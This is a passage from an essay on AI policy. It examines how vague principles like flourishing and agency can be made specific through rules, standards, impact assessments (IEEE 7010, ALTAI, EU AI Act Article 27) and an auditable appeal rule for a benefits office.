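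This could be a disagreement about facts. Someone might support the President's order because they believe that AI will cure diseases and make people richer, and that regulation will delay both. Someone else might want the same cures and prosperity but believe that unregulated chatbots will harm children, and that a transparency law would barely slow the industry. Those two people have the same idea of a good life. Evidence about how such laws affect the industry and how chatbots affect children could bring them closer to agreement.

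They might also disagree about values, such as how much risk to children is acceptable for the sake of growth, or whether a state should be free to make its own choice. The memo gives no reasons, so it doesn't show which kind of disagreement this was.

In the order itself, though, the word seems to have no practical effect. The order cites a statute to define "artificial intelligence" but doesn't define flourishing or say how to tell whether the policy has promoted it. Without the words "human flourishing", officials would probably rescind the same rules. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court. The declaration's preamble is no more precise, but its signatories can argue about specific demands, such as testing chatbots before release to see whether they increase suicidal thoughts.

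People can agree to ban a practice for different reasons. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both endorsed the declaration, though they presumably have very different ideas of a good life. Laffin (2026), in *America couldn’t govern AI if it wanted to*, is therefore too pessimistic in arguing that regulation needs a shared morality that the United States no longer has.

### Making a principle more specific

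Principles in medicine often conflict. In the early twentieth century, the philosopher W. D. Ross argued that people have several basic duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others, and that each holds unless a weightier one conflicts with it. He left the weighing to people's judgement. Henry Richardson objected in 1990 that this kind of weighing is arbitrary, because nobody can show how they arrived at the weights. He proposed specification instead, in which people rewrite their norms in more detail until it is clear what to do.

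In *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, Furlan sets out Richardson's three conditions for specifying a general norm. Anything that fully satisfies the specific norm must also satisfy the general one. The specific norm must add something substantial, such as what should be done, or where, when, how, by whom or to whom. What it adds must also be relevant to the general norm.

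For example, a hospital might turn "respect autonomy" into a duty to follow the instructions that patients wrote, while still competent, for when they could no longer decide. A doctor whose patient is in a coma then knows to look for those instructions. Specification can also remove a conflict between principles. If a competent patient refuses a treatment that would help, respect for autonomy seems to require withholding it, and the duty to do good seems to require giving it. The conflict disappears if the hospital specifies the duty to do good as a duty to offer beneficial treatment and to give it to competent patients who accept it.

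Critics reply that this merely hides the weighing. The hospital's version removes the conflict because whoever wrote it put autonomy first, and a more paternalistic hospital could specify the same two principles the other way round. This is true, but the hospital's version is still an improvement, because patients can read it and argue with it, unlike a weighing that takes place in a doctor's head.

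Furlan also doubts that a specified norm can both satisfy the original and change its content. The two are more compatible than he suggests. If a host asks a guest to bring a cake and later asks for a lemon cake, the request has changed, but a guest who brings a lemon cake still satisfies the original request.

His more serious objection is that no finite set of rules can capture a moral idea completely. Kind acts share no single feature that someone could describe without already understanding kindness. Furlan quotes the philosopher John McDowell, who thought that however carefully people write a moral code, following it mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. If so, specific rules can make a criterion usable, but someone has to remain free to notice when following them would be wrong.

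Morley, Elhalal and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics as a service*, defend general principles by comparing them to a constitution. A country's constitution isn't expected to explain how to regulate medical appliances, because more detailed laws do that. The comparison helps against the complaint that principles are too general to guide action, but it helps less against the complaint that they change nothing, because countries have courts to enforce their constitutions and most AI principles have nothing similar.

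### Why not write a rule for everything?

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what counts as a breach, from standards, which leave some of that decision to whoever judges the case. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, and a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. A driver doing 45 on an icy road outside a school obeys the rule but probably breaches the standard.

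Utah's legislators considered a rule of this kind for companion chatbots. The bill, which had passed the state House when PYMNTS reported on it, would require chatbots to remind children every hour that they are not talking to a human and to encourage them to take a break. Compliance would be easy to check. But a lonely child could quickly dismiss the reminder, and a company could comply while designing the rest of the conversation to keep the child there. A standard that forbade companies to make children emotionally dependent would cover both problems, though companies would find it harder to know whether they were complying.

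The legal scholar Louis Kaplow pointed out in 1992 that rules tend to cost more to write and standards tend to cost more to apply. Suppose a regulator could spend $200,000 writing a detailed rule and $10 applying it to each case, or $20,000 writing a standard and $500 on each case. The rule is cheaper once

200,000 + 10*n* < 20,000 + 500*n*

which is true from the 368th case onwards. So rules suit common decisions that are much alike, such as thousands of acne prescriptions. Standards suit decisions that are rare or very different from one another, such as whether a city should use software to choose whom to investigate. A duty to protect agency could sensibly stay general for the city and become a list of rules for the clinic.

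The case for standards assumes that someone competent and independent will apply them. Judges have made "reasonable care" fairly predictable by deciding many cases and publishing their reasons. If the company that sells a chatbot is the only judge of whether it respects its users' agency, a standard gives the company more freedom than a rule would. Morley and colleagues found that almost all tools for translating AI principles into practice were either so flexible that companies could pick a convenient interpretation or too strict to adapt to different contexts.

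### Clear cases and contested ones

A word can have unclear borders and still be clear in most cases. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a park. The rule plainly covers cars and may or may not cover roller skates, but uncertainty about skates doesn't justify allowing cars.

Both criteria have clear cases. A benefits office whose software stops payments without giving reasons, and whose staff can't change the result, fails to respect claimants' agency in any ordinary sense of the word. A chatbot that urges a lonely teenager to drop his friends is bad for him on nearly every theory of flourishing. A reviewer who could recognise only cases like these would still prevent some serious harm.

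But this reply works only against vagueness in the strict sense, where people share an idea but are unsure how far it extends. Some disagreements are about central cases. One person will say that the woman who knows the evidence and still wants an AI partner instead of a human one is plainly living well, and another will say that she plainly isn't. Unlike the skates, she is not a borderline case of flourishing, so a more precise word would not settle the disagreement.

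Safety and fairness are contested as well, and few people want to abandon them. Fairness is a good example because researchers have made it very precise without ending the disagreement. Suppose software checks benefit applications from two groups of 1,000 people, and one group has more applications with serious errors:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with serious errors | 200 | 100 |
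| Applications the software flags | 200 | 100 |
| Flagged applications with serious errors | 100 | 50 |
| Other applicants whom it flags wrongly | 100 of 800 (12.5%) | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |

In both groups, the software finds half of the serious errors, and half of the applications it flags contain one. But an applicant in group A who has made no serious error is more than twice as likely to come under suspicion as one in the other group. As long as the groups differ in how often they make serious errors, imperfect software can't be equal on all three measures. Amsterdam chose to equalise the risk of a wrongful investigation. People can dispute that criterion, but it was precise enough for the city to test whether Smart Check met it.

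So anyone who rejects flourishing because people disagree about it should be equally suspicious of fairness. But flourishing and agency have had much less practical development than safety, which engineers and regulators have spent decades turning into crash tests, drug trials and pressure limits. Most people also agree on the main harms that safety rules should prevent, such as death and injury. Some of the work on flourishing and agency, like London and Heidari's formal model, does not yet provide a procedure that a busy reviewer could follow.

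### Three attempts to turn the words into a procedure

IEEE 7010, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2020, is a procedure for assessing how an AI system affects people's well-being. An assessor first identifies who will use the system and who else it might affect, and asks some of those people about it. The assessor then chooses indicators from a dozen areas of life, including health, work, community and satisfaction with life, and collects data on them before and after deployment. The assessor uses the results to improve the system, then repeats the process.

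This could work quite well for Daniel's chatbot. An assessor who chose an indicator for community might ask users how often they see friends, and would have a good chance of noticing the football. But IEEE 7010 is a "recommended practice", so companies don't have to follow it, and it sets no level at which a product fails. If users saw their friends half as often after a year, the company could record this, adjust the chatbot's tone and keep selling it.

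The EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, also from 2020, is a questionnaire by an expert group that the European Commission appointed. Its seven headings include "human agency and oversight" and "societal and environmental well-being". The assessor answers questions such as whether people might rely on the system too much, whether it might encourage attachment or addiction, and what the organisation has done about these risks. The online version turns the answers into a chart with recommendations.

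These questions are more specific than "respect agency", and a developer who had never thought about attachment might learn something from them. But organisations use the list voluntarily to assess themselves, and no answer prevents them from deploying a system. The maker of a companion app could answer truthfully that its product creates attachment, say that a pop-up message addresses this, and launch the next day.

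The AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment is the only one of the three that the law will require. Under Article 27, public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance must carry one out before they first use certain high-risk systems. The assessor has to describe

- how, for how long and how often the organisation will use the system;
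- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harm it might do them;
- how people will oversee it; and
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The organisation must then notify the authority that supervises the market. This requirement is due to start on 2 December 2027, along with the Act's other duties for the high-risk uses it lists.

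Amsterdam would probably have had to carry out such an assessment for Smart Check and record the risk of wrongly investigating people. But Article 27 doesn't define a failing result, and the authority doesn't have to approve the assessment before the organisation goes ahead. The Act can stop a deployment in other ways, because it bans some practices and Article 26 requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed puts people's health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. An honest assessment could therefore produce evidence that forces an organisation to stop, though the organisation would usually be the first to judge whether the evidence required it to.

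EU privacy law has a stronger arrangement. If an organisation finds a high risk in its data protection assessment that it can't reduce, it has to consult the data protection authority before processing the data, and the authority can forbid the processing.

The assessment required by Article 27, the only compulsory one of the three, would also not cover Daniel's chatbot. An ordinary companion chatbot is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and its maker is neither a public body nor an insurer. Yet flourishing and agency made the most difference to the verdict in Daniel's case.

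All three procedures turn general words into tasks that someone can carry out, so the complaint that such words can't guide anyone is exaggerated. But the procedures don't specify what result would count as failure, and they don't give anyone outside the organisation the power to act on it. A company using IEEE 7010 could define failure by announcing in advance that it would stop enrolling people if, for example, its users saw friends a fifth less often than a control group. The power to act on that result from outside would have to come from a regulator, a court or a contract.

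### From "respect agency" to a rule that someone can check

Even well-meant attempts to turn a principle into practical requirements can lose its meaning. Morley and colleagues describe a framework that Digital Catapult, a British innovation agency, uses with AI start-ups. Its top level defines autonomy as the power to decide, including the power to decide whether to decide. At the next level down, this becomes a requirement to be "open and understandable in communications". A company could meet that requirement by clearly telling its customers that they have no say.

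The benefits office that stopped a man's housing benefit over a late form could try to do better. Each step below settles a question that the principle leaves open, and each involves a tradeoff.

| Version | What it settles | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Respect the agency of people who claim benefits | Whose agency | Caseworkers who lose their discretion, and citizens who live under the system |
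| Let claimants influence decisions about their own benefits | Which decisions | Any say in whether the office uses the software at all |
| Let claimants have a decision to stop their benefit reconsidered | How they can influence it | People who are too ill, frightened or busy to object |
| Let them do so before the money stops, by speaking to an official who can reverse the decision | When, and with whom | People whom the office investigates without stopping their money |

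An auditor still can't check the last version, because it doesn't say how long claimants have or what counts as proof. The office could turn it into this rule:

> The office writes to claimants at least 14 days before a payment stops, giving the reason and a phone number. If a claimant objects in that time, the payment continues until an official with the power to reverse the decision has spoken to them and recorded the reasons for the outcome.

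Every three months, an outside auditor could examine 200 decisions to stop a benefit. If the office broke the rule in more than four of them, the software would lose its authority to stop payments until the office fixed the problem. Unlike the three procedures, this arrangement specifies an audit result that would halt the system.

The numbers are partly arbitrary. Nobody could show that 14 days respects agency and 13 doesn't, and a longer period would mean paying more money to people who aren't entitled to it. That is no reason to avoid choosing a number, since the voting age is arbitrary in the same way and elections would be much worse without one.

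A bigger problem is that the office could follow the rule perfectly and still fail the man. He rings on the tenth day and explains that his mother was dying. The official listens for two minutes, writes "form received late, decision correct" and stops the payment. The auditor finds a letter, a call and a recorded reason, so the case passes. The rule guarantees the man a conversation but can't guarantee that what he says will affect the decision. It therefore doesn't meet Richardson's first condition, because the office has followed the rule without respecting his agency.

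The office could also require officials to ask about a claimant's circumstances and allow them to excuse a missed deadline. The auditor could then count how often they excuse one. If officials had excused nobody in 500 calls, that would be a good reason to investigate. But if the office set a target, officials might excuse the easiest cases to meet it.

Another office might draw a different rule from the same principle, such as letting every claimant choose at the outset whether software or an official decides. That would do more for people who never complain, but it would probably cost more. The principle doesn't show which rule is better. As Mittelstadt argues, each office would have to defend its own choice, and it would learn more about what each rule leaves out by asking claimants before adopting one.

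The office could also keep the general principle in force alongside the rule. A claimant could then appeal to an outside reviewer on the grounds that officials had followed every step without giving the claimant a real say. The reviewer would still have to interpret the vague phrase "a real say", but only in the few cases that reached an appeal. If the reviewer published the reasons for each ruling, officials would gradually learn what they had to do on the phone.
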